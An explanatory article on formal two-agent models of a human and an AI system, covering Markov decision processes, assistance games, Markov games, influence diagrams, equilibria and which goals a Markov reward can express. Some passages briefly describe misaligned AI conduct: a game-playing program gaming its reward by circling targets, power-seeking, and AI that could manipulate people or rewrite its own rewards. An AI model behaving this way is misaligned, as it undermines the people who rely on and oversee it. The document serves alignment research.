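# Formal models of humans and AI systems as interacting agents with their own goals

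## Humans and AI systems as agents in one model

Some research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend, uses mathematical models of two agents, one representing a human and the other an AI system. Each has a goal, and the actions of both change a shared environment. Researchers use these models to work out when an AI system would help a person, when it would accept being shut down, and what people can expect from a system whose goal is unrelated to theirs. The mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act by collecting numerical rewards, and from game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. Below, H is the human agent and A is the AI agent, whatever letters the original papers use.

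### One agent and its goal

The simplest case has a single agent. An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, and the environment is whatever those actions affect. A state describes everything the model represents about the environment at one moment. For a robot in a building, the state could be just the room where the robot stands. In each state the agent picks an action, and a transition function gives the probability of each possible next state. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every situation it can face. A reward function represents the goal by assigning a number to each state (or to each pair of state and action).

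Rewards arrive step by step, so the model needs a way to add them up. The discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. The value of a state under a given policy is the total that the agent can expect from there on:

V = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward in the present state, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. An optimal policy maximizes this total. The states, actions, transitions, rewards and discount factor together form a Markov decision process. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probability of each possible next state depends only on the present state and action.

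Suppose a robot stands at a junction at step 0. If it turns left, it enters a room at step 1 and collects a reward of 1 at that step and at every later one. If it turns right, it spends steps 1 and 2 in a corridor that pays nothing, then reaches a room that pays 2 a step from step 3 onwards. Neither room has a way out. With γ = 0.9 the two routes are worth:

- left: 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9
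- right: 2 × (0.9³ + 0.9⁴ + …) = 2 × 0.729 / (1 − 0.9) ≈ 14.6

The optimal policy turns right when γ is above about 0.71 and left when γ is below that, although the rewards do not change. With γ = 0.5, for example, the left route is worth 1 and the right route only 0.5.

The corridor gives no reward, but a robot at its entrance can expect 16.2 because the better room is two steps away. That figure is the entrance's instrumental value, meaning its worth as a means to goals rather than the reward received there. A terminal goal is what an agent values for its own sake, and the reward function expresses it. The junction has instrumental value under more than one terminal goal. A robot with rewards only in the left room can reach them from the junction, and so can a robot with rewards only in the right room, but either would be permanently stuck if it entered the wrong room.

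Much of the worry about advanced AI builds on this observation. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) lays out the argument that someone who knows nothing about an agent's final goals can still predict some of its instrumental ones, such as resources and information, if the agent is at least minimally rational about means. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that agents will not necessarily pursue something just because it would raise the chance of reaching many goals. This objection does not apply inside a Markov decision process with an optimal agent, since the agent by definition takes whichever route has the highest value. It applies to the use of the model, because someone has to show that a real system is close enough to optimal for the result to carry over.

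### What it means to say that a system has a goal

The definition of a reward function does not require an agent to feel or want anything. A modeller who gives an agent a reward function claims that the agent behaves as if it were pursuing that reward, and that this description predicts what the agent will do next.

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) called this way of predicting the intentional stance. The predictor first treats the object as a rational agent, then works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and what it ought to desire, and finally predicts that it will act to further those desires in light of those beliefs. The parts of a Markov decision process correspond closely to the parts of this method. The reward function represents desires, the agent's knowledge of states and transitions represents beliefs, and the optimal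 policy is the prediction.

Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what a thing will do. The physical stance relies on its physical make-up, the design stance on how it was designed to work, and the intentional stance on the beliefs and goals attributed to it. People take the design stance when they assume that an alarm clock will ring at the hour they set. For a chess computer, the first two stances are impractical for most observers, and it is far easier to reason that the machine will not take a knight because it would lose a rook by doing so. The intentional stance also works on thermostats and even lightning, so successful prediction alone is not enough to justify attributing a goal. Attributing a goal to a thermostat adds nothing to a description of its design. It is useful to attribute a goal when doing so predicts behaviour that the simpler descriptions miss, especially in situations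 the observer has not seen before.

Dennett held that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts well is a believer in the fullest sense, but the models do not need so strong a claim. Their assumption is closer to an earlier passage of his, quoted in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), which says that some computers are intentional systems because the stance predicts their behaviour most efficiently, whether or not any computer can have thoughts or desires. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay on AI safety, draws on Dennett's work to recommend asking how much sense it makes to treat a system as an agent instead of debating whether it "is" one.

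Economists have had a similar argument about people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preferences by choices alone, without reference to mental states. His proposal led to revealed preference theory, in which "she prefers tea" means that she picks tea when coffee is also on offer. Most economists did not fully adopt his proposal. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend the opposite view, that preferences and beliefs are real phenomena on a par with electrons and other unobservables in science. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, keeps the behavioural reading of preference but concedes that a theorist needs some facts about the mind to say which options a person is choosing between.

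Thoma's concession applies to AI models too. A robot that turns right at the junction may be seeking the reward in the right room, or something else that it mistakenly expects to find there. Its behaviour supports a claim about its goal only when combined with an assumption about what it believes its options are.

### Why one agent was not enough

Early formal work on alignment mostly modelled one agent and left the human outside the model. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), an agent acts on an environment and receives observations, and a user conveys intentions through a separate channel, for example by scoring the agent's behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the user specifies the reward function. The human is a source of reward, and the model does not include the human's own choices about how to live with the machine.

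Writing down the right reward function is hard. OpenAI once rewarded a program for points in a boat-racing video game, and the program learned to score well by circling through targets without finishing the race. An alternative is to have the machine infer the reward function from what people do. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out this approach in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that observed behaviour is optimal and looks for a reward function that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for good behaviour.

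Ng and Russell faced the problem that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. At the junction, for example, an observer who knows that γ is 0.9 and sees the robot turn right can conclude only that the right room gives at least about 1.23 times as much reward per step as the left. The true ratio could be two or a thousand. A robot with a reward of zero everywhere might also turn right, since no route would be better than any other. Ng and Russell proposed choosing a reward function that makes the observed behaviour better than its alternatives by the largest margin, which is sensible, though the behaviour itself does not single out that function.

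*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two further problems with having a machine learn a person's reward function and act on it. First, a robot that copies the reward function of someone who wants coffee will try to get coffee for itself. This is easily fixed by giving the robot the fixed objective of maximising the human's reward and having it learn what that reward is. The second, more fundamental problem is that inverse reinforcement learning assumes the person acts efficiently, as if no robot were there. But making coffee quickly is a poor way to teach someone to make it. A person who knew the robot was learning would slow down, point out the spare supplies and explain what to do if the pot stays on the hotplate too long.

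If a model treats the human, H, as an agent with a policy to choose, it can show why H would teach the AI system, A, and why H might mislead A or hold back from relying on it. In a Markov decision process with A as the only agent, H's behavior is a fixed pattern inside the transition function. The pattern may depend on the state, so H can react to A, but H has no reasons to do one thing rather than another. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make this point about an earlier model by Fern and colleagues, in which a helper infers the hidden goal of a person who is part of the environment.

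### Principals, agents and incomplete contracts

Economists had already studied this situation as the principal–agent problem, in which one party, the principal, gives a task to another, the agent, whose interests or knowledge differ from the principal's. In the usual example, economists ask which terms of employment would lead an employee to do what the employer wants.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the comparison between AI systems and human employees is imperfect, because employees have their own desires. They argue that misalignment in AI comes entirely from a gap in information, because designers who could state the correct reward function could program it.

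Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, took the comparison furthest. They liken a reward function to a contract. An ideal, complete contract would set the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world, so that the agent always earned the most by serving the principal. Real contracts are incomplete. A promise to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday doesn't specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. People fail to foresee contingencies, find them too much work to think through, or leave out conditions that no court could verify. Sometimes they leave gaps on purpose and plan to renegotiate when they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find a counterpart for each in reward design: unforeseen side effects, the cost of engineering, learning problems that no known method solves, and plans to revise the reward later.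 They conclude that wrong reward functions are routine and largely unavoidable, and that designers should ask which incomplete reward function works best.

In contract theory, Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that strong incentives on the measurable parts of a job can worsen performance on the parts that can't be measured. A school that pays teachers by test scores gets more test preparation and less creative problem-solving, so a flat salary may serve it better. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to self-driving cars. Speed is easier to reward than consideration for other drivers, so a designer may get better driving overall by deliberately rewarding speed only weakly.

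Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use the example of a vase to show that human contracts include unwritten terms, which reward functions lack. A robot is rewarded for moving boxes across a room, and after training someone puts a vase in its path. The robot knocks the vase over because its reward function includes nothing about vases. A human mover under a contract with the same wording walks around it, knowing that courts, employers and ordinary disapproval would enforce the unwritten terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will have to give machines access to such outside norms. They propose this as a research agenda and do not test it experimentally.

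They also explain why a machine built to serve might need a goal of its own in the model. The designer sets A's goal, so in principle A should need no incentives, but A acts on the reward function as stated, which may differ from what people value. Once running, A pursues its stated rewards even where that leaves H worse off, which gives H reason to act against it. The two are then in a strategic contest, whatever caused the mismatch. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call such a system weakly strategic, and reserve "strongly strategic" for one that could also manipulate people or rewrite its own rewards.

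LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, makes the same comparison but puts more weight on information. Between people, conflicting interests are neither necessary nor sufficient for a principal–agent problem. A fully informed principal could in theory set terms that gave a selfish agent reason to serve the principal's interests, and an agent who shared those interests could still do the wrong thing out of ignorance. LaCroix holds that artificial agents differ because they have no inherent values, only objectives that people program, so an error in the objective is enough to cause a problem. He also asks who the principal is, since developers, users and other people the system affects may want different things. Choosing a model with a single H settles that question before the analysis starts.

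Both comparisons assume that A's goal is the objective its makers wrote down. A system that learns by trial and error could end up pursuing something else that happened to earn reward during training. Most two-agent models leave out this possibility because they include a reward function for A but not how A came to have it.

### Two goals in one game

Because H and A each choose a policy, the natural setting is a game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a game, now usually called an assistance game, in which H and A share a single reward function that only H knows. Other researchers give A a reward function unrelated to H's. The general form of both is a Markov game, which is a Markov decision process with several agents and a reward function for each.

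Each agent's best action now depends on what the other does. Suppose H and A must drag a box that neither can move alone. H wants the box in the left room, and A wants it in the right room. Each cell of the table gives H's payoff first and A's second.

| | A pulls left | A pulls right |
|---|---|---|
| **H pulls left** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **H pulls right** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

A best response is the policy that earns an agent the most when the other agent's policy stays fixed. If H pulls left, A's best response is to pull left too, which earns 1 instead of 0. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. This game has two equilibria in which neither agent randomizes, one where both pull left and one where both pull right. The definition does not determine which one the agents will reach.

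If A instead has the same payoffs as H, both receive 3 when the box goes left and 1 when it goes right. Both pulling right is still an equilibrium, because if either agent switched alone, both would receive 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave this coordination problem aside. The best pair of policies in their model is the best that H and A can do if they coordinate perfectly in advance.

The two versions of the game also show that "alignment" can mean different things. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield define it as a relation between two goals, so an AI is misaligned when the reward function behind its behaviour differs from the true welfare of the people concerned. Leike and colleagues define it as a relation between behaviour and a goal, so a policy solves the alignment problem if the resulting behaviour matches the user's intentions. When A has its own payoffs, the agents' goals conflict,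 but H still gets the best possible result if both pull left. If both pull right when A shares H's payoffs, H gets 1 instead of a possible 3, even though their goals are identical.

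## Decision models with more than one agent

In the box-dragging example, H and A each choose once and the game ends. Most questions about AI systems involve a series of choices, each of which changes what the agents can do next. A Markov game models such a series. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as the stochastic game, and Michael Littman brought it into reinforcement learning in 1994 as the Markov game. *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that researchers use the two names interchangeably.

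### One step of play

With two agents, a Markov game has seven parts:

(S, X_H, X_A, T, R_H, R_A, γ)

S is the set of states, and X_H and X_A are the sets of actions available to H and A. The transition function T gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the actions of H and A. R_H and R_A are their reward functions, and γ is the discount factor. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the same definition for any number of agents.

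Suppose the box stands at the junction, and each agent receives its reward once, when the box enters a room. H gets 3 and A gets 1 if the box enters the left room, and the reverse if it enters the right. H's policy is to pull left. A's policy is to pull left with probability 0.6 and right with probability 0.4. One step then goes as follows:

1. Both agents observe the state, "box at the junction".
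2. Each picks an action from its own policy without seeing the other's choice.
3. The transition function determines the next state. The box moves only if both agents pull the same way, so it enters the left room with probability 0.6 and otherwise stays put.
4. Each agent receives its own reward for the new state, and the next step begins there.

With γ = 0.9, the junction is worth about 2.5 to H under these policies. It would be worth 2.7 if A always pulled left and 0 if A always pulled right, with H's policy unchanged. A state's value to H in a Markov game therefore depends on A's policy as well as H's own, whereas in a Markov decision process the single agent's policy is enough to determine it.

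In a Nash equilibrium of a Markov game, each agent's policy is a best response in every state. Fink proved in 1964 that every discounted Markov game has at least one equilibrium in which both policies depend only on the current state. *Algorithms in Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes this result as an extension of John Nash's theorem, and *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* adds that the equilibrium may not be unique.

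The choice of permitted policies affects what agents can do to each other. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits them to Markov policies, under which an action depends only on the current state and the step number. Two agents with such policies could take turns going first through a narrow door, one on even steps and the other on odd steps. Neither could punish the other for going out of turn, because their policies don't depend on what happened before. A modeller who wants to study threats, promises or trust has to include the relevant history in the state or allow policies that depend on it.

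### Order of moves and hidden information

In the box game, both agents pull at once. If H instead pulls first and A sees the pull, A earns something by pulling the same way and nothing by pulling the other way. H can therefore pull left and expect A to follow. If A pulls first, the box goes right for the same reason. A Markov game can represent turn-taking without any new parts by giving the agent whose turn it isn't only one action, "wait".

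An agent may also see only part of the state. *Phi-Actor-Critic* (2026) adds an observation function to the game, which specifies what each agent sees in each state. The agent's policy must then be based on its observations. If a robot's camera does not cover the hallway, its next action will be the same whether or not somebody is standing there. Memory is useful in such a game because earlier observations can help identify the current state.

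Modellers can also hide an agent's goal, usually by treating it as part of the state that only that agent observes. Assistance games hide H's reward function from A in this way. A modeller could instead hide A's goal from H, which is closer to the situation of someone who oversees an AI system and has only its behaviour as evidence.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that private information can lead agents with the same goal to miscoordinate and agents with competing goals into conflict. An observer who sees only that the agents failed therefore cannot tell whether their goals differed.

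### How the two rewards relate

If H and A always receive the same reward, researchers can use the model to study communication and coordination, including how A might find out what H wants and how the two might end up pulling the box to the worse room. The model cannot show A knowingly working against H, because A would lose whatever H lost. Hammond, Chan and colleagues reserve "miscoordination" for failures between agents with the same goal and "conflict" for failures to cooperate between agents with different goals.

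In a zero-sum game, whatever one agent gains, the other loses. The alignment question is how much H can guarantee itself when A tries to minimize H's payoff. The answer is unique because every equilibrium gives H the same payoff. Suppose one equilibrium gave H a payoff of 6 and another gave H only 4. In the first, A already holds H's payoff as low as it can given H's policy, so that policy guarantees H at least 6 against anything A does. H could switch to that policy in the second and gain at least 2, so the second would not be an equilibrium.

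A zero-sum model is pessimistic about an AI system whose goal is unrelated to people, since harming them does not in itself benefit the system. The model fits deliberate attacks better. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveys training methods in which an attacker searches for prompts that draw harmful output from a defender, and the defender learns to resist them.

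Cai and colleagues also describe a game between two candidate policies for a language model. Both answer the same prompt, and each one's payoff is the probability that people prefer its answer. The two payoffs add up to 1 instead of 0, but this constant shift typically leaves the equilibria unchanged, as *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* notes. An equilibrium policy wins at least half of its comparisons against any rival. The equilibrium is unique in a version that penalizes both policies for straying from a reference model and considers only policies that can produce the same answers as that model. Both players are versions of A. People only judge the answers and have no actions or rewards of their own, so the game can't show how a person would respond to the finished system.

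In all remaining cases, the rewards are mixed, meaning that the agents' interests partly agree and partly differ. The original box game is one example, because both agents want the box to move but disagree about where. Most models of an AI system with its own goal also have mixed rewards. These models can show whether H and A compete for the same resources and whether both could gain from a bargain.

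### What influence diagrams add

A multi-agent influence diagram shows which facts each decision depends on. The seven parts of a Markov game do not show this, because the state bundles all the facts together. *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2001; journal version 2003) introduced these diagrams. Ovals stand for chance events, rectangles for decisions and diamonds for payoffs. An arrow into a decision means that the agent knows the value of the variable at the other end when it chooses. An arrow into a chance event or a payoff means that the event or payoff depends on that variable.

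*Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) explains how multi-agent influence diagrams differ from ordinary ones. An ordinary influence diagram has a single decision-maker, so it can represent an adversary's choice only as a chance event with fixed probabilities. In a multi-agent diagram, the choice is a decision the adversary makes in light of what others do.

In Koller and Milch's example, Alice wants a patio with a view of the ocean, but her neighbour Bob's tree is in the way, and she considers poisoning it. Bob can't tell whether she has done so, but he can see whether the tree is sick and can pay for a tree doctor. Alice then decides whether to build the patio, knowing whether a doctor came but not how healthy the tree is.

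Koller and Milch say that one decision relies on another if the agent making it needs to know the policy behind the other to choose well. Bob's decision about the doctor relies on neither of Alice's decisions, because he sees the sick tree and the poison affects his payoff only by making the tree sick. Alice's decision about the patio relies on Bob's policy, and her decision about the poison relies on both of the others. Koller and Milch can therefore solve the game one decision at a time, first the doctor, then the patio, then the poison.

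This method fails when two decisions depend on each other, as in the box game, where each agent's best pull depends on the other's. Koller and Milch's algorithm finds clusters of such decisions and solves each cluster as a small game. They tested it on landowners along a road, each of whom decides what to build and cares only about the nearby plots. With four landowners, a standard payoff table would need about 4.7 × 10²⁷ entries. Their algorithm solved a version with 34 landowners in about an hour and 21 minutes. The savings depend on the structure of the problem, and a diagram can be much larger than the equivalent game tree when the available choices vary a lot with what happened earlier.

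An agent that sees another agent's action may still need to know the policy behind it. In a card game that Koller and Milch describe, one player looks at a card and bets, and the other sees only the bet. The second player cannot infer anything about the card from the bet without knowing the first player's betting policy. Someone who oversees an AI system is in a similar position when the system acts on information that only it has. For example, a request for more time could mean that a task is hard, but only if the system does not also make such requests when tasks are easy.

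Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, extend these diagrams so that modellers can use them to answer questions about interventions. They add a node for each agent's policy, with arrows from whatever the agent takes into account when it chooses that policy. They also require the modeller to state the rule by which agents choose, such as playing a best response or settling for a result that is good enough. Game theorists traditionally treat that rule as part of the method for solving the model rather than part of the model itself.

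These additions let the modeller distinguish a change that agents know about when they choose their policies from one that comes afterwards. A standard Markov game would require a separate calculation for each. For an AI system, the first case is training the system with a monitor already in place, and the second is adding the monitor after training has fixed the system's policy.

### When the value of a state is undefined

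An example in *Reasoning about Causality in Games* also shows the main difficulty with mixed rewards. A worker, who is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy, decides whether to go to university. A firm's automated hiring system sees the worker's education but not their temperament. A job is worth 5 to the worker, and university costs 1 for a hard worker and 2 for a lazy one. The firm gains 3 from hiring a hard worker, loses 2 from hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 from turning a hard worker away.

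If the worker and the firm both play best responses, there are three kinds of equilibrium. In the first, nobody goes to university, the firm hires everyone, and the worker's expected payoff is 5. In the second, everyone goes because the firm always hires graduates but often rejects other applicants, and the worker's expected payoff is 3.5. In the third, only hard workers go, and only half the time, and the worker's expected payoff is 4. Because all three follow from the same payoffs and the same assumption about rationality, Hammond, Fox and colleagues use a set of numbers to describe how well off the worker is.

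The two-route junction from the single-agent example has the same problem when there are two agents. These figures are illustrative calculations, not a published result. H and A both stand at the junction. Going left is worth 9 to an agent whatever the other does. Going right is worth 14.6 to an agent that goes alone, but if both go right, they block each other in the corridor permanently and each get 0. Each cell gives H's payoff first.

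| | A goes left | A goes right |
|---|---|---|
| **H goes left** | 9, 9 | 9, 14.6 |
| **H goes right** | 14.6, 9 | 0, 0 |

There are two equilibria without randomization, in which one agent goes right and the other goes left. In a third equilibrium, both agents randomize. If A goes right with probability p, going right is worth 14.6 × (1 − p) to H, which equals the 9 from going left when p is about 0.38. The same holds with the agents swapped, so if each goes right with probability 0.38, neither can gain by changing its policy. They then block each other about 15% of the time, and each gets 9 on average.

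The junction is therefore worth 14.6 to H in one equilibrium and 9 in the other two. Its value to H is not well defined until the modeller picks an equilibrium, and the same is true of any measure of instrumental value based on the value of a state. H can guarantee a payoff of 9 whatever A does. This is a lower bound on H's payoff in all three equilibria, but it does not show whether H can do better.

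Allowing for imperfect agents only adds to the equilibria to choose from. *Paths to Equilibrium in Games* (2024) defines an approximate equilibrium, in which no agent could gain more than a small amount ε by changing only its own strategy. If ε is 5.6 or more, the pair of strategies in which both agents go left also qualifies.

A shared signal, such as a traffic light that sends each agent right half the time and left the other half, would be worth 11.8 to each. Both would have reason to obey it, which makes this a correlated equilibrium. *Phi-Actor-Critic* uses this concept to address equilibrium selection. But both agents would also have reason to obey a light that always favoured A, so someone still has to choose which signal to use.

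### Giving both agents one reward

The modeller can avoid deciding whose interests should prevail by giving A the same payoffs as H. The best pair of policies is then for H to go right and A to go left, which makes the junction worth 14.6 to H. As in the box game with shared payoffs, a worse equilibrium remains, in which H goes left, A goes right and the junction is worth 9, so the modeller has to assume that the agents coordinate on the best pair.

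This works because the shared reward is H's own. If both agents instead received the sum of the two original payoffs, the best total would be 23.6. They could reach it with either agent on the right, so maximizing the total would not determine H's part of it.

Assistance games give both agents H's reward. This is a reasonable starting point for studying how A might learn what H wants, but not for studying what happens when the agents' goals differ, because it assumes that their goals are the same.

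### Fixing who commits first

The modeller can also have one agent commit to a policy before the other responds. Game theorists call the result a Stackelberg equilibrium. The leader works out the follower's best response to each policy the leader could adopt, then commits to the policy that gives the leader the highest payoff. If H leads at the junction, H goes right, A goes left, and H gets 14.6. If A leads, H gets 9. The payoffs are the same in both versions, so who gains depends entirely on the order the modeller chose.

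The order of moves does not determine which agent wins without a further assumption about the follower. Suppose H moves first, and A's policy is to go right whatever H does. H's best response is to go left, which gives A its highest payoff, so this is a Nash equilibrium in which the second mover wins. But it depends on a threat that A would have no reason to carry out, because if H did go right, A would get 0 by following its policy and 9 by deviating. Game theorists exclude such cases by requiring each agent's policy to be a best response even in situations that the policies never bring about. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) introduced refinements of this kind to influence diagrams. The Stackelberg definition already includes the requirement, since the follower always plays a best response. Cai and colleagues note that it also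 assumes a particular choice when the follower has several equally good responses, which matters if those responses give the leader different payoffs.

An empty threat by A becomes credible if A can bind itself to carry it out, for instance by running code that H can read and nobody can change. The leader is then whichever of H and A can make a visible and irrevocable commitment, which is not necessarily the one that moves first.

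### Freezing one agent's policy

A modeller can also have H learn a policy, freeze it, and let A learn a best response. H's behaviour is then part of A's environment, so A faces an ordinary Markov decision process. Every state has a definite value to both agents, except where A's best responses tie. Some experiments on agents with unrelated goals use this method, on the grounds that a powerful AI system would learn much faster than people can adapt.

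A has no trained policy yet when H learns, however, so the modeller must supply a stand-in. Suppose the stand-in moves at random and goes right half the time. H then gets 7.3 on average from going right and 9 from going left, so it learns to go left. When A learns afterwards, it goes right and gets 14.6, while H gets 9.

Suppose instead that A stays left while H learns. H learns to go right, for a reward of 14.6. When A then learns, H is already using the right-hand route, so A must go left for a reward of 9. A learned last in both cases, with full knowledge of H's policy, but it did better than H only in the first. H goes right whenever the stand-in goes right with a probability below about 0.38. At that probability the two routes are equally good for H, which is why the same figure appears in the randomized equilibrium.

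The learning order alone therefore does not decide who gains. H came first and A responded both when H learned against a random A and when H was the Stackelberg leader, but H got 9 in the first case and 14.6 in the second. A leader anticipates the response to its policy, but the H that learned against a random A adapted only to that stand-in and was then frozen, without considering how a trained A would respond. If A had also been trained against a stand-in, an H that always stayed left, both agents would go right and get nothing.

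## Goals as functions of the state of the environment

In the box and junction examples, each agent gets a numerical reward that depends on which room the box or the agent is in. Many two-agent models likewise assume that a goal is a function R(s) of the state alone, and that the agent maximizes the expected discounted sum of its rewards.

With two agents, the state s describes both, so H's reward can depend on where A is. The reward can't depend on how A got there or what either agent did earlier, unless the state records it.

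The assumption that a goal is a function of the environment's state works well for chess. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) assigns a reward of 1 to every won position, −1 to every lost one and 0 to the rest. Players protect the queen only because it helps them win, so the queen needs no reward of its own. Other goals are harder to express this way.

### Keeping a promise

Suppose A can promise H at step 0 to keep out of the left room. At step 1, A is in the hall and can either enter the room or stay put. A wants to enter if it has made no promise and to stay out if it has. If the state consists only of A's position, entering leads to the same state whether or not A made the promise. R(s) is then the same in both cases, so no choice of R makes staying out better after a promise and entering better otherwise.

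A modeller could instead use R(s, a, s′), which assigns a number to each combination of a state, the action taken there and the state that follows. This function can penalize entering the room without penalizing an agent that was already there. The penalty still doesn't depend on whether A made a promise, because the promise would have come a step earlier.

A utility function over whole histories is more general because it doesn't have to be a sum of separate rewards for each step. It assigns a number to each complete sequence of states and actions, so it can give −1 to every history in which agent A promises and then enters, and 1 to every history in which A enters without having promised.

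The modeller can also keep R(s) and add a yes-or-no variable, "promise outstanding", to the state. R(s) can then be −1 in the left room with a promise outstanding and 1 in the left room without one. This produces the same behaviour as the utility function over histories but doubles the number of states. Twenty separate promises would multiply the number of states by 2²⁰, about a million.

A reward function is Markov if it depends only on the present step, as R(s), R(s, a) and R(s, a, s′) do. The same goal, keeping a promise, therefore has a Markov reward in one model of this hallway but not in another.

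### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single numerical reward. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines this hypothesis for Markov rewards in environments whose states are fixed in advance. In its setup, a designer, Alice, has a task in mind, and a learner, Bob, maximizes whatever reward she writes down. Alice may describe her task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of fixed-length sequences of states and actions. Either ranking may leave some pairs unranked. For each kind of description, Abel and colleagues found tasks that no Markov reward captures.

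One of these tasks works like the logical operation XOR ("one or the other but not both"). In a simple version, Bob alternates between two rooms, and in each he can press button 1 or button 2. Alice accepts any policy that presses different buttons in the two rooms. Let f(1) and f(2) be the total discounted reward from pressing each button in the first room, and g(1) and g(2) the same for the second room. If both acceptable policies are optimal, with value M, then

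f(1) + g(2) = M and f(2) + g(1) = M

Adding the two equations and regrouping gives

[f(1) + g(1)] + [f(2) + g(2)] = 2M

The bracketed terms are the values of the two policies Alice rejects. Neither can exceed M, the best possible value, so each must equal M. Any reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal therefore makes the unacceptable ones optimal too. Abel and colleagues show that changing the discount factor or the transition function does not help.

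"Always move in the same direction" is another such task, if Bob moves on a grid and Alice doesn't mind which direction he picks. Alice can easily get one acceptable behaviour, for instance by rewarding every step north. But no Markov reward on grid positions ranks all four constant-direction policies above every other policy.

Reward also sometimes cannot express a task because the task concerns a state that Bob never reaches. If two policies differ only in what Bob would do in that state, they earn the same reward from the starting state, so Alice cannot use reward to rank one above the other. Similarly, if somebody is always watching the AI system in a model, an overseer cannot use reward to express a preference about what the system would do unobserved.

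Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or shows that none exists. For a set of acceptable policies, it works as follows:

1. For each acceptable policy, compute how often Bob can expect to visit each state and take each action there, with later visits discounted. The policy's value is the sum of these figures multiplied by the rewards, so it is linear in the unknown rewards.
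2. Do the same for the "fringe", meaning every unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single state.
3. Require all acceptable policies to have the same value, and require that value to exceed the value of every fringe policy by at least ε.
4. Look for the rewards that make ε as large as possible. If ε is above zero, those rewards express the task. Otherwise no Markov reward does.

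Checking the fringe is enough because improving a bad policy one state at a time can make it optimal. The resulting sequence of policies must cross the fringe, and every acceptable policy already does better than the policies there.

Abel and colleagues ran the algorithm on randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no suitable reward. The share of sets with a suitable reward fell as the policies in a set became less alike. They caution that such trends may not hold in other environments.

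Some failures come from the requirement that acceptable policies tie. If Alice accepts every policy except pressing button 2 in both rooms, the three acceptable policies can tie for first place only if the fourth does too. But a reward of 1 for each press of button 1 puts all three above the fourth, which is enough if Alice doesn't require a tie.

Abel and colleagues also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. In a two-agent model, H's policy is part of A's environment, so a reward that produces the right behaviour with one person may not produce it with another.

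### Axioms for reward

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out which goals do have a Markov reward. They describe a goal as a preference between probability distributions over finite histories. Their first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of utility:

- **Completeness:** for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
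- **Transitivity:** an agent that likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence:** an agent that prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to a coin flip between a banana and chocolate.
- **Continuity:** if the banana ranks between the other two, some gamble between apple and chocolate is exactly as good as the banana.

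An agent that satisfies all four acts as if it maximized the expected value of a utility function u over histories. The change in u at each step can serve as a reward, but in general it depends on the whole history. To get a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Let t be a single step and let X and Y be two possible continuations. The axiom requires that

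u(t, then X) − u(t, then Y) = γ(t) × [u(X) − u(Y)]

where γ(t) is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that may differ from one kind of step to another. Putting the same step in front of two continuations can shrink the difference between them or remove it, but can't reverse it. Bowling and colleagues prove that a preference has a Markov reward with such a discount factor exactly when it satisfies all five axioms.

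A's preferences violate the fifth axiom if the state doesn't record the promise. Let X be entering the room, Y staying out, and t the step in which A makes the promise. A prefers X to Y if it has made no promise and Y to X if it has, so putting t before both reverses the preference. If the state does record the promise, entering with a promise outstanding is a different continuation from entering without one, so A's preferences no longer violate the axiom. Bowling and colleagues show that the XOR task violates the same axiom. The task about an unreachable state instead conflicts with their assumption that two policies are equally good if they produce the same histories.

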